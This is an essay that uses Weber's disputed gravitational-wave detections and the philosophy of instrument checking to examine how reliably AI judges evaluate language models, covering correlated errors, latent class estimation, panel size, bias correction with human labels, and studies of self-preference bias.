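People testing thermometers at least agreed that there was a temperature to measure. In the late 1960s the American physicist Joseph Weber claimed to have detected gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. He used aluminium bars that a passing wave should disturb, and to guard against local noise he counted an event only when two widely separated bars responded together. He found about a thousand times more events than calculations from Einstein's theory allowed, and six other experiments found none.

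Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, interviewed the physicists involved in 1972 and again in 1975, and drew from their dispute an argument he called the experimenter's regress. A good detector is one that gives the correct result, which depends on whether strong waves are reaching the Earth. But to find that out, physicists need a good detector. So when a rival's bar detected nothing, Weber could say that the rival had built a bad bar.

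Collins contrasted this with a type of laser that was known to be hard to copy. A laboratory might fail several times to build one, but nobody argued over whether it had succeeded, because a working laser could vaporise concrete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Experiment in Physics*, he accepted that this "readily" broke the circle. He thought that without such a plain outcome, formal criteria could not settle the matter, and the scientific community ended the argument by negotiation, influenced partly by careers and social interests.

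Allan Franklin of the University of Colorado replied that the physicists had good reasons for rejecting Weber's result. *Experiment in Physics* (1998), a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry he co-wrote, sets out the case. Weber's critics exchanged data and analysis programs and confirmed each other's results. They also analyzed their own data with Weber's preferred method, in case theirs had hidden the waves, and still found none.

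They also injected signals, feeding a detector pulses of known energy and checking whether the pulses appeared in the analysed results. This tests the whole chain from bar to printout without anyone having to know whether gravitational waves are arriving. A detector's failure to find waves is meaningful evidence that there is little to detect only if the detector can find the injected pulses. The critics' detectors found them, but Weber's did not, and neither did the critics when they used his method of analysis.

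Weber responded to his critics by suggesting that a wave might release energy stored inside the bar, making his detector more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, describes how Ronald Drever and his colleagues tested this idea. For two months they injected pulses too small for their detector to register, to see whether stored energy would amplify them, but none became detectable. Weber later argued that real waves produced longer pulses than his critics expected and that his analysis was better at finding long pulses, but Drever had already looked for them and found none.

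Collins replies to Franklin that an injected pulse is only a substitute for a gravitational wave. In a short note on the dispute, Collins says that Weber could have held out longer by denying that an electrical pulse affects the bar as a wave would. He also says that Franklin misreads him, and that he never claimed that the critics were irrational or that replication is impossible. Franklin grants in the encyclopedia's notes that the case is unusual. In most experiments nobody doubts that the substitute signal is adequate, and where there is doubt, physicists work hard to remove it.

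Collins is right that the injected pulses could not prove the point, because they showed only that a detector could find injected pulses. But to reject them as a test, Weber would have had to suppose that his analysis caught real waves while missing the pulses, and that his critics' analysis did the opposite. He would then have had to explain the difference, and others could have tested his explanation, as Drever did with the stored energy.

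Some of the evidence against Weber did not depend on injected pulses. He admitted to a programming error that had created false coincidences between his two detectors. He also reported coincidences between two recordings made four hours apart, which could not have been genuine, so his method could find signals where there were none.

Collins (2011) recalls in *Gravity's Ghost* that by about 1975 hardly anyone believed Weber, though he never changed his mind. Physicists first detected gravitational waves in 2015, with far more sensitive instruments, and the waves are much weaker than Weber's results implied.

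### Rebuilding the ship at sea

The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared science to a ship whose crew has to rebuild it at sea, plank by plank, because it can never dock. According to Rational Realm, a philosophy website, the image assumes that inquiry has no end in sight, that pressure from science and society keeps forcing changes, and that nothing solid outside science can guide the repairs. Neurath allowed scientists to reject even a report of an observation if other observers contradicted it or if the observer was unfit to observe, such as a pilot short of oxygen.

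On this view, people can test any one instrument with the help of others, and later test the others too, even though nobody can stand outside all instruments at once and compare them with reality. That limit is therefore no excuse for leaving a particular instrument untested.

The image also suggests a limit that matters more for AI. The crew must stand on sound planks to replace a bad one, so if all the planks are rotting from the same cause, the crew may have nowhere to stand.

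The philosopher Ian Hacking used small dark spots in cells to explain the value of using different instruments. Biologists saw the same pattern of spots through ordinary light, fluorescence, electron and other microscopes. These work by different physical processes and produce different false images, so it would be an absurd coincidence if they all produced the same false spots. The agreement between Pouillet's three kinds of thermometer supported −40°C in the same way.

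Difference alone would not have been enough in any of these cases. The tests also had to be ones that an instrument or analysis could fail, as Regnault's mercury thermometers and Weber's analysis did, and rivals had to be able to examine the results. Weber later published evidence that did not get this scrutiny. His 1976 paper reported that his results did not depend on where he set the threshold for counting a signal, in response to an accusation that he had adjusted it to get more events. Franklin observes that perhaps the only way to check this was to let another physicist reanalyse Weber's data, but nobody tried, and physicists ignored the paper.

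### Language models as instruments

The first of these points is the most doubtful for language models, because their weaknesses may not differ enough. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used large sets of multiple-choice answers and counted how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. With four options, models that chose among the wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The paper found that errors were substantially correlated, and more so between more accurate models.

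Some of this overlap may come from the questions, since some wrong answers tempt people as well. But when one model checks another, a shared mistake goes unnoticed whatever its cause. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but the ones they do make seem more likely to coincide. This is awkward because people will naturally pick the strongest model available as a judge.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude and Google DeepMind's Gemini. Each model gave probabilities for 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The correlation between any two models' errors was between 0.74 and 0.82, where 0 would mean no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. The paper suggests that the models may have learned from much of the same internet text, had similar further training on human feedback, and share the same basic design.

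These correlations probably overstate the models' shared faults. If two excellent forecasters each give an unpredictable event a 50% chance, both will be off by the same amount in the same direction whether or not it happens. Human forecasters would show some of this correlation too. The multiple-choice results are better evidence of shared mistakes, because those questions had correct answers that a model could have known.

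Comparing two mercury thermometers made with different glass can reveal errors caused by the glass, but not errors caused by the mercury. Similarly, comparing chatbots from rival companies can reveal errors specific to one company, such as those caused by its training choices, but not errors caused by the text and methods that all the companies use.

Tests that language models can fail are easier to devise. A researcher can plant a known error in a text and check whether an AI judge finds it, much as physicists injected pulses into their bar detectors. Collins's objection applies more strongly here than it did to Weber. A judge that catches a planted arithmetic error may still miss the plausible, well-phrased mistakes that models make on their own, and nobody has a theory of those mistakes as good as the physics of a vibrating bar.

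Anyone can send the same question to a public chatbot and compare the replies. But while Weber's critics could exchange data and programs, outsiders usually can't see the text that a commercial model learned from. Readers of a figure such as Anthropic's 26% are in the same position as the physicists who read Weber's 1976 paper.

Temperature also differs from much of what AI judges assess in that a thing has only one temperature, so Regnault could treat disagreement as proof of error. *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, which considers Chang's ideas in relation to health research, argues that the meaning of temperature can be standardised and that of quality of life cannot. The quality of an essay seems closer to quality of life. If two chatbots disagree about the ending of the writer's draft, one of them may be wrong, or the ending may suit some readers and not others.

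Many other tasks have one right answer, including most arithmetic and much programming. For these, the pattern of agreement among several judges can give some evidence of each judge's accuracy without an answer key, but only if their errors are independent enough.

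## What statistics says about AI judges

Doctors faced this problem long before AI judges existed. They often have to evaluate a new test for a disease by comparing it with an older test that also makes mistakes, at an unknown rate. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) showed that we can use the results of the two tests to estimate the error rates of both, even if we don't know any patient's true condition.

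### Two tests and no answer key

The method needs two groups of patients, with the disease more common in one than in the other. Everyone takes both tests. A patient can be positive on both, on the old test only, on the new test only, or on neither. These four shares add up to 100%, so any three determine the fourth. Each group therefore provides three independent shares, for a total of six. There are six unknowns: how common the disease is in each group, how often each test misses it, and how often each test reports it in a healthy person. If the tests err independently, the six shares are enough to calculate all the unknowns.

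Suppose two AI judges mark the answers to a set of easy questions and a set of hard ones, and we see only their verdicts. To keep the algebra short, we assume both judges have the same error rates.

| | Easy set | Hard set | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers each judge accepts | 76% | 48% | 28 points |
| Answers both judges accept | 65.6% | 34.8% | 30.8 points |

Suppose each judge accepts a share *s* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones. The easy set contains more correct answers, which raises each judge's acceptance rate in proportion to *s* − *f*. If the judges err independently, it raises their joint acceptance rate in proportion to *s*² − *f*². Dividing the joint increase by the individual increase gives *s* + *f* = 30.8/28 = 1.1. Multiplying this sum by each judge's acceptance rate on the easy set, 0.76, and subtracting the joint rate, 0.656, gives *s* × *f* = 0.18.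 Therefore *s* is 0.9 and *f* is 0.2.

So each judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. This means 80% of the easy answers and 40% of the hard ones are correct, and we found all four figures without an answer key.

The method still has to assume that the judges are better than guessing, which is a modest assumption for most AI judges. Judges that accept 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, on sets that are 80% and 40% correct, produce exactly the same table as judges that accept 20% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, on sets that are 20% and 60% correct. Hui and Walter point out that the solutions come in mirror-image pairs, and an investigator needs the assumption to choose between them.

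Their own example was tuberculosis. They compared an established skin test with a newer one, using 555 people from a school district and 1,322 from a sanatorium. The method estimated that the tests missed 3.4% and 3.1% of cases, close to the 3.0% and 3.3% they missed among 362 patients whose disease a laboratory culture had confirmed. This comparison covers only missed cases, because a test can't give a false alarm for someone who has the disease.

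### Judges that share errors look more accurate

*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the method's three assumptions: the disease is more common in one population than the other, each test works equally well in both populations, and the tests err independently of each other among subjects with the same true condition.

The assumption of equal accuracy probably doesn't hold well for AI judges, since a wrong answer to a hard question is harder to spot. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that a judge's error rates can depend on the records of agent activity it reads, so evaluators can't in general measure the rates on one agent and apply them to another.

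A failure of independence does more damage because the data may show no sign of it. If the second judge repeats the first one's verdict, mistakes included, on a random half of the answers, each judge still accepts 76% of one set of answers and 48% of the other, but they now jointly accept 70.8% and 41.4%. The same algebra gives a sum of 1.05 and a product of 0.09 for the two rates being estimated, so the judges appear to accept 96% of correct answers and only 9% of wrong ones, when the real rates are still 90% and 20%. If the second judge repeats every verdict, the method makes both judges look flawless.

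*Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods* describes the same effect in medicine, where positively correlated errors between tests lead the analysis to overestimate the tests' accuracy on both sick and healthy people. The paper found no convincing sign of such correlation among laboratory methods for identifying one gene variant, and argues that assuming independence is sometimes reasonable. Keddie, Baerenbold and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, are less optimistic. They simulated five tests on 500 people, a thousand times for each pattern of dependence. When the tests shared errors and the analysis ignored this, the estimates were biased and their stated margins of error too often missed the true value.

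Keddie and colleagues describe two common reasons why diagnostic tests make the same errors. Severe cases are easier for every test to detect, so all of them tend to miss the mild ones. Tests that rely on the same mechanism also tend to fail together. Hui and Walter give an X-ray and a blood test as an example of two tests whose errors should be unrelated. Two language models that learned from much of the same text seem more like two blood tests, so they may make many of the same errors.

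An analyst can add terms for shared error to the equations. *Determination of the Diagnostic Performance of Laboratory Tests* does this for two coronavirus tests, with one term for infected people and one for uninfected people. But with two groups of people, that makes eight unknowns for six observable quantities. Adding a third group doesn't solve the problem, even though it brings three more quantities and only one more unknown. If the tests work equally well in every group, the groups differ only in their proportions of infected and uninfected people, so the only new information from a third group is its proportions. However many groups the analyst adds, she is still two facts short and has to make up the difference with assumptions or further tests.

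Adding judges helps to some extent. With enough of them, a statistical model can detect when two agree suspiciously often compared with the rest. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) combines verdicts in this way without labels. But if all the judges make the same mistake, the pattern of verdicts is the same as if they had all been right, so no model of their agreement can distinguish the two cases.

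### How many judges a panel is worth

Suppose a team gives up on finding each judge's error rate and hopes that a large panel will average the errors away. If *k* equally noisy judges err independently, the variance of their average error is 1/*k* of one judge's variance. If the errors of every pair have correlation *r*, the variance is (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)/*k* instead. The panel is therefore worth this many independent judges:

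*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With nine judges and a correlation of 0.6, that is 9/5.8, or about 1.6.

| Correlation of errors | 3 judges | 9 judges | 100 judges | No panel can exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 9 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.4 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, borrows this formula from survey statistics and points out that its result cannot exceed 1/*r*. *RoPoLL* (2026) uses the same limit to justify a panel of only three judges, assuming a correlation between 0.3 and 0.5.

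Cleverer ways of combining the votes don't remove the ceiling. Kohli tried weighting judges by their accuracy and using a standard method that estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes. Even with access to the correct answers, the established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Weighting can reduce the influence of a mistake only if some judges avoid making it.

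The formula has to use the correlation between judges' errors, not their verdicts, because two perfect judges always agree. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) applies the formula to repeated verdicts from a single model, and it calculates the correlation separately for correct and incorrect answers because mixing them would make an accurate model look highly redundant. Separating them requires knowing which answers are correct, so a team can't tell from its panel's votes alone how many independent judges the panel is equivalent to.

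The formula also describes only how far errors scatter. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that it applies to averaging standardised errors, and it does not predict how often a majority will be right. It also leaves out any bias that every judge has to the same degree. If nine judges all give every essay five points too many, those five points don't vary, so they add nothing to the correlation. The formula may then give a count of nine full judges, although their average is five points too high.

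### How a weaker judge reverses a ranking

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a biased judge can rank the worse of two models above the better one. The bias therefore matters even to someone who only wants to know which model is better.

Suppose a judge marks a model's answers to 100 yes/no questions as correct when they match its own. The judge's answers are right on 70 of them. Models A and B both get those 70 right. Model A also gets 10 of the other 30 right, and model B gets 20.

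| Questions | Judge's own answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | right | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | right | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | right |
| 10 | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| **True score** | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| **Score from the judge** | | 90 | 80 |

A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so A and the judge agree whenever both are wrong. A therefore gets 70 points for questions both answer correctly and 20 for questions both get wrong. B correctly answers 10 more of the questions the judge gets wrong, and loses a point for each. A copy of the judge would score 100, 30 points more than a model that answered every question correctly.

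The proof assumes that the better models are right wherever the judge is. Real models don't fully meet this assumption, though Dorner and colleagues cite earlier evidence that better classifiers are mostly right wherever worse ones are. They also tested a more realistic case on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Llama-3-70B, which answered 79% of the questions correctly, judged the ten models that led a public leaderboard in July 2024. The resulting ranking was badly out of order but not reversed.

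A judge can be much less accurate than that and still rank models correctly. In another experiment, Dorner and colleagues used an artificial judge that was right only 60% of the time but made its mistakes at random, and it ranked the models almost perfectly. In the yes/no example, such a judge would agree with 60% of a model's right answers and 40% of its wrong ones, so A would score 56 and B 58. The gap is smaller than the true one but has the right sign, and with enough questions it would be detectable. A judge's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether its rankings are correct, because it doesn't measure how the judge's mistakes relate to the models' mistakes.

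People usually defend an AI judge by citing its rate of agreement with human experts. A judge with 85% agreement still disagrees with the experts on 15 cases in 100. If it is too generous in all 15, or too harsh in all 15, the model's score will be 15 points too high or too low. The judge could be too generous to model A and too harsh to model B, so 85% agreement guarantees the right order only when the true gap between them is more than 30 points. The best models often differ by one or two points, and guaranteeing their order would require agreement of 99% or more with the human scores for each model.

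This is the worst case, and most judges will do better, but you can't tell from the agreement rate whether a particular judge is close to it. If a model is right 90% of the time, even a judge that approves everything agrees with the experts on 90% of cases. Dorner and colleagues suggest averaging the share of good answers the judge accepts and the share of bad answers it rejects. A judge that approves everything then scores 50%, the same as guessing.

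### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

Prediction-powered inference uses some human labels to measure an AI judge's bias and subtract it. Suppose an AI judge marks 10,000 answers and accepts 88% of them. The team picks another 200 answers at random and has both the judge and human experts mark them. The judge accepts 87% of these and the humans accept 80%, so the judge's rate is 7 percentage points too high. Subtracting 7 points from the original 88% gives a corrected estimate of 81%.

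*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the estimate in this form, as the judge's average minus its mean error on the labelled cases, and proves that it is unbiased, meaning correct on average over repeated samples. This holds however biased the judge is, because the labels measure the bias directly. The correction applies to the average, not to individual answers, so the team learns that the judge accepted too many answers but not which of the 10,000 it should have rejected.

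The labelled answers must be a random sample of the same kind of answers the judge marked. If the experts labelled only short answers because they are quicker to read, the 0.07 might be quite wrong for long ones. Reusing the 0.07 for a different model would also be a mistake. According to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), most studies that apply the method to AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results. A team that uses earlier results to pick the closest contests to label needs one of the newer versions of the method.

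The judge's 10,000 verdicts add only modest precision. Suppose that, of the 200 labelled answers, the judge wrongly accepted 22 and wrongly rejected 8, so it agreed with the humans on 85%. The human labels alone give an estimate of 0.80, with a margin of about 5.5 points either way. A refined version of the method weights the judge's verdicts according to their correlation with the human verdicts, which gives an estimate of about 0.806 and reduces the margin to 4.9 points. The team could have got the same precision without the judge by labelling about 57 more answers.

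### Why the saving stops at a factor of two

The saving in human labels depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. A judge with correlation ρ accounts for a share ρ² of the variance in the human verdicts. Machine verdicts are cheap, so the team can collect enough of them to estimate that share almost exactly, which leaves only the remaining 1 − ρ² to be estimated from the human labels. Because the variance of an average is inversely proportional to the number of cases, n labels combined with the judge's verdicts give the same precision as n/(1 − ρ²) labels alone.

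In the example, ρ is about 0.48, which gives a factor of 1.3. A correlation of 0.7 would give a factor of about 2, and 0.9 about 5. Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better if it samples cases uniformly at random and uses only the verdicts.

They then prove that the factor can't exceed 2 when the judge is no more accurate than the model it is judging. If a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right, a judge no more accurate than the model makes at least 100 mistakes in marking them. The judge is most informative if it makes exactly 100 mistakes, all of them rejections of good answers. Every answer it approves is then right, but it rejects 100 good answers along with the 100 bad ones, so a rejected answer is as likely to be good as bad.

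Before the judge's verdicts, the total variance is 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 90. Afterwards, the 800 approved answers are certain to be right and only the 200 rejected ones are in doubt. Each rejected answer is equally likely to be right or wrong, so it has a variance of 0.25, and the total is 200 × 0.25 = 50. The labels are therefore worth 90/50 = 1.8 times as much. For a model that gets 990 answers right, the same calculation gives 1.98. The factor approaches 2 as the model's accuracy approaches 100%, but always stays below 2.

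Any other arrangement of the mistakes does worse, because a judge that makes at least as many mistakes as the model always rejects at least as many good answers as bad ones. Its rejections therefore never resolve much of the uncertainty about which answers are good. At the other extreme, a judge that approves all 1,000 answers also makes 100 mistakes and saves nothing.

The limit falls to 1.125 under the pattern that reversed the ranking of A and B, in which the model is right whenever the judge is right. For A, the factor is only 1.03, so adding the judge's verdicts to a hundred labels helps about as much as adding three more labels.

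These are upper limits, and Dorner and colleagues often found savings well below them. On MMLU, the best possible factor stayed under 2 in every case except one, where leading models judged the far weaker Llama-2-7B. On MT-Bench, in which experts choose the better of two chatbot replies, GPT-4 as judge came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. They also report that earlier studies rarely found gains of more than 50%. The models in these experiments date from 2024 or before, so newer judges may do better or worse on the same tests. But the proof applies to any judge that is no better than the model it judges, as is usually the case when a company releases a model stronger than all earlier ones.

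Letting the judge express uncertainty helps somewhat. When Llama-3.1-405B gave each answer a probability instead of a plain verdict, the savings on MMLU rose. The savings factor slightly exceeded 2 for a model that was 5% less accurate than the judge, but stayed below 2 for the stronger Claude 3.5. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor was below 2 in all 57 MMLU subjects, even though a judge that is weaker overall could be stronger in a subject such as law.

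A bigger saving is possible when checking an answer is much easier than producing one. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises to 4. A judge that can run a program and see whether it crashes may well be that accurate, but one that has to decide whether an essay is good probably isn't. The limit also applies to poorly instructed crowdworkers whose majority vote is less accurate than the model.

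### Accepting a little bias

The proof covers only unbiased methods, so one way around it is to accept some bias to get a steadier estimate. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* does this by limiting the judge's possible error rates. In the example, the judge wrongly accepted 22 of the 40 answers that the humans rejected, which suggests an error rate of about 55%, but with so few cases a plausible range would be roughly 46% to 63%. The method calculates such a range for each of the judge's two error rates. It then keeps the error rates within those ranges and looks for the combination of error rates and model quality that best fits all the human and machine verdicts.

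The limits stop the estimate from drifting to an implausible value when labels are scarce. If a range misses the true rate, the estimate will be biased, and narrow ranges miss more often. In the paper's tests, mean squared error, which counts both bias and scatter, was up to about 9% lower than for comparable methods. A version that sorts cases by the judge's confidence lowered it by up to about 30%, with the largest gains where labels were fewest. The ranges come from the same human labels, so the method makes better use of the independent evidence but doesn't add any.

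*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends first using the judge's scores to organise the sample that humans will label. A team could, for instance, make sure the sample includes enough low-scoring answers. The paper recommends more elaborate corrections only if they improve the result enough to justify their full cost.

### When a judge's bias can be identified

In many evaluations, the judge sees two answers and picks the better one. AI judges often prefer longer or more elaborate answers, and a natural remedy is to estimate how much a judge favours length and subtract it. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, prove that the comparisons contain no information about how much to subtract.

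Their model gives every answer a quality score and adds a bonus for length. The judge's choice depends on the difference between the two totals. Suppose a judge's choices imply a total of 3 for a long answer and 2 for a short one. The long answer may have a quality of 3 and no bonus, 2 and a bonus of 1, or 1 and a bonus of 2. All three predict the same choices whatever answer it is compared with, so more comparisons can't show which is correct. Xu and colleagues confirmed this with 48 sets of verdicts from real judges. Every size of bonus fitted the data equally well, and using 26 times as many comparisons made no difference.

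Software that estimates the bonus for length will still produce a number, but that number comes from a built-in assumption, usually that long answers are no better on average than short ones. In Xu and colleagues' simulations, subtracting the estimated bonus helped when the assumption was roughly true and did harm once the correlation between quality and length passed a point somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. Where careful writers also tend to write more, this correction penalises careful work. It improved results on one benchmark designed with attractive but inferior answers and made them worse on two others.

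An evaluator can test for a preference for whichever answer comes first by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders. If the judge picks the first one both times, quality can't be the reason. Xu and colleagues extend this idea to length by presenting the same content in a terse version and an elaborate one. The quality is the same by construction, so any consistent preference between them is bias, and evaluators can measure its size. Regnault similarly changed the glass of his thermometers while keeping the temperature fixed.

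This works only for features that an evaluator can change without changing the answer's quality. Adding empty phrases to an answer is easy, but isolating self-preference is much harder because an answer from the judge's own model usually differs from another model's in substance as well as origin.

Machine verdicts alone can't show whether the correction helps, however many there are, but a few trusted human labels can, and they are cheap to collect. Xu and colleagues apply the correction only if it brings the judge's ranking closer to a small set of human verdicts. With at least ten labelled items, this rule never wrongly applied the correction in 6,000 trial decisions, though their data can't rule out an error rate of up to 6%.

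### Distinctions that the evaluator does not draw

All these methods work with a judge's verdicts, and some information never reaches those verdicts. A short lemma in *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) shows that if two inputs register as the same to an evaluator, it must give both the same verdict, because it computes the verdict from what it registers. If a judge is given two versions of a mathematical proof, one sound and one with a gap the judge doesn't register, it will pass both or fail both, and repeating the question won't help.

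The lemma is close to a truism, but it identifies a limit of correction. If human labels show that the judge passes too many proofs, a team can lower the average by the right amount. The team still can't use the judge's verdicts to tell those two proofs apart, so the correction doesn't help it decide which one to publish.

The human experts are evaluators too, with their own limits. Certifying those limits would take a better evaluator, whose limits would need certifying in turn. Mahran observes that this regress, a version of the problem of the criterion, has no privileged end point, whether the evaluators are people or language models. For some tasks, people can stop at an outcome that doesn't depend on anyone's judgement, such as whether a program crashes, but for an essay they have to rely on readers' judgement.

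The corrected figure of 0.81 therefore estimates the share of answers the human experts would have accepted. If fluent but wrong answers fool them too, so that they accept 5 percentage points more answers than they should, the true figure is about 0.76. More labels from the same experts would make the team more certain of 0.81 but would not correct this error.

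## What tests of AI judges have found

An AI judge is least useful when it makes the same mistakes as the model it judges. This overlap should be greatest when a model judges its own answers, so researchers have spent several years measuring self-preference, an AI judge's tendency to score its own outputs higher than they deserve.

### Why the raw figure misleads

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions, and the first model's answer is better on 80 of them. If the first model then judges the 100 pairs and picks its own answer 86 times, up to 80 of those picks may be correct, so the 86% figure is a poor measure of its bias.

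Subtracting 80 from 86 doesn't isolate the bias either. The model may have picked its own answer on 76 of the 80 questions where that answer was better and on 10 of the 20 where it was worse. The difference of six is then the ten undeserved wins minus the four deserved wins it missed. Recent studies therefore look only at the questions where the judge's own answer was worse and count how often it picks that answer anyway, which in this example is 10 times out of 20, or 50%.

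In 2023 Lianmin Zheng and colleagues saw signs that some AI judges favoured their own answers, but had too little data to be sure. Arjun Panickssery and colleagues reported in 2024 that models favoured their own summaries of news articles, and that this preference was correlated with an ability to recognise their own writing. The result attracted attention because it suggested that models identify their own work and rate it more favourably as a result.

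Human experts can help show whether a model's high scores for its own work are deserved. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared feedback on programming students' answers from OpenAI's o1 with feedback from nine teaching assistants. Three researchers rated the model's feedback higher on average, so ranking it first would have been right. The AI judge rated its own feedback even higher than the researchers did. But a judge that gives everyone high scores would do that too, so we also need to know how it scores other people's work.

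### What a matched control removes

An AI judge that picks its own answer on half the questions where that answer was worse does not necessarily show self-preference, because a judge guessing at random would do the same. The judge is also likely to have trouble telling which answer is better on these questions, since it got them wrong.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, control for this confusion. They keep the question and the rival's better answer, but replace the judge's own worse answer with a worse answer from another model and ask the judge again. If the judge picks its own worse answer on 10 of the 20 questions and the other model's on 9, only one of its ten undeserved wins is due to authorship.

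Roytburg and colleagues re-ran four earlier studies with 16 models and 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference remained when the judge's own answer was not in the comparison. They attribute this share to the judge's uncertainty on questions it can't answer well itself.

The average combines judges that differ widely. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time and other models' wrong answers about equally often, so it showed no self-preference. The larger Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answers 65.4% of the time and other models' about 42% of the time. The bias was zero or negative in 44% of the experiments, which raises the average reduction. The finding that about a tenth of the measured bias is real therefore may not hold for every judge.

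The correction was largest for the news summaries from the 2024 study. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 picked their own inferior summaries about half the time, and other models' inferior summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often. This reverses the best-known result in the field, but the finding is partly circular because GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior. It followed instructions that the researchers had adjusted using a small set of human judgements.

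A possible objection to the control is that a judge may find its own wrong answer more plausible than another model's because it reflects the judge's own misconception. Roytburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge, and found results consistent with the main ones, though less precise. That is reassuring for mathematics and multiple-choice questions. It is much harder to establish that two answers are equally bad for translations and open-ended instructions, where other language models decided which answer was better.

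The reanalysis is no reason to trust these judges more. Llama 3.1 8B showed no self-preference on MMLU, but it still chose a wrong answer over a right one in more than a third of the comparisons where it had answered the question incorrectly itself. A team that uses a model to check the model's own work gets those errors whether they come from favouritism or confusion. The remedy depends on the cause. Hiding who wrote an answer might fix favouritism, but fixing confusion requires giving the judge more information or replacing it with one that can answer the question.

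### Marking one criterion at a time

Many developers no longer ask a judge which of two answers is better. They give it one answer and a rubric, a list of criteria that the answer either meets or doesn't. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether self-preference survives this change. Twelve models produced answers and then judged all twelve sets, on three collections of tasks:

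- IFEval contains 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as "no commas".
- LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. The judge reads a program and predicts whether it will pass a particular test.
- HealthBench contains 5,000 medical conversations with criteria written by people, some of them subjective, such as the tone of a reply.

Pombal and colleagues measured how often a judge wrongly passed criteria that an answer had failed. They divided the judge's error rate for its own answers by its average error rate for answers from other model families. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. This is fairer than a raw count because a judge that is equally lenient to all models also gets 1.

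| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
| Qwen 3 235B (Alibaba) | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 1.08 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

Most of the ratios are close to 1, and on IFEval only two of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 on IFEval is based on only 32 failed criteria and is consistent with no bias.

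On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs failed, or 38%, against about 2% for programs from unrelated models, a ratio of 20. Yet 97% of its verdicts were correct overall, so anyone who checked only its overall accuracy would have considered it an excellent judge and missed that it was poor at finding its own bugs.

One likely reason is that if GPT-5 misreads a problem when writing a program, it may misread it the same way when predicting whether the program works. Another is that a strong model's failures are subtler than a weak model's, so any judge would miss more of them. Pombal and colleagues tested this second explanation by comparing GPT-5 with one strong model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. The ratio fell to between 5 and 12, depending on the comparison, so the second explanation accounts for a good part of the original figure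 but not all of it.

No program can check which judge is right on HealthBench, so the researchers used a majority vote of five AI judges as the reference. Compared with this panel, and after adjusting for general strictness, GPT-5 favored itself by about 4.6 points out of 100, which could change which of two leading models ranks first. The panel included a model from OpenAI. When the researchers removed it, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67, so including that model had masked some of the bias.

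### Length, familiarity and self-recognition

The ratio rose with output length on some tasks. On LiveCodeBench, it was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of each judge's own outputs and 5.32 for the longest. On HealthBench, it rose only from 0.96 to 1.10, and IFEval showed no clear trend. Pombal and colleagues suggest that longer outputs are harder to evaluate, which fits the view that much self-preference comes from difficulty.

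Another proposed explanation for self-preference is that judges score familiar text higher, whoever wrote it. Researchers measure familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds each next word in a text probable. If familiarity were the whole explanation, self-preference should disappear when a judge's own outputs and other models' outputs are equally familiar. Among the most familiar quarter of outputs, the self-preference ratio was 0.94 on IFEval and 1.03 on HealthBench, but 1.48 on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench. Familiarity alone therefore doesn't explain the LiveCodeBench result, although the test is limited because judges rarely produced high-perplexity text.

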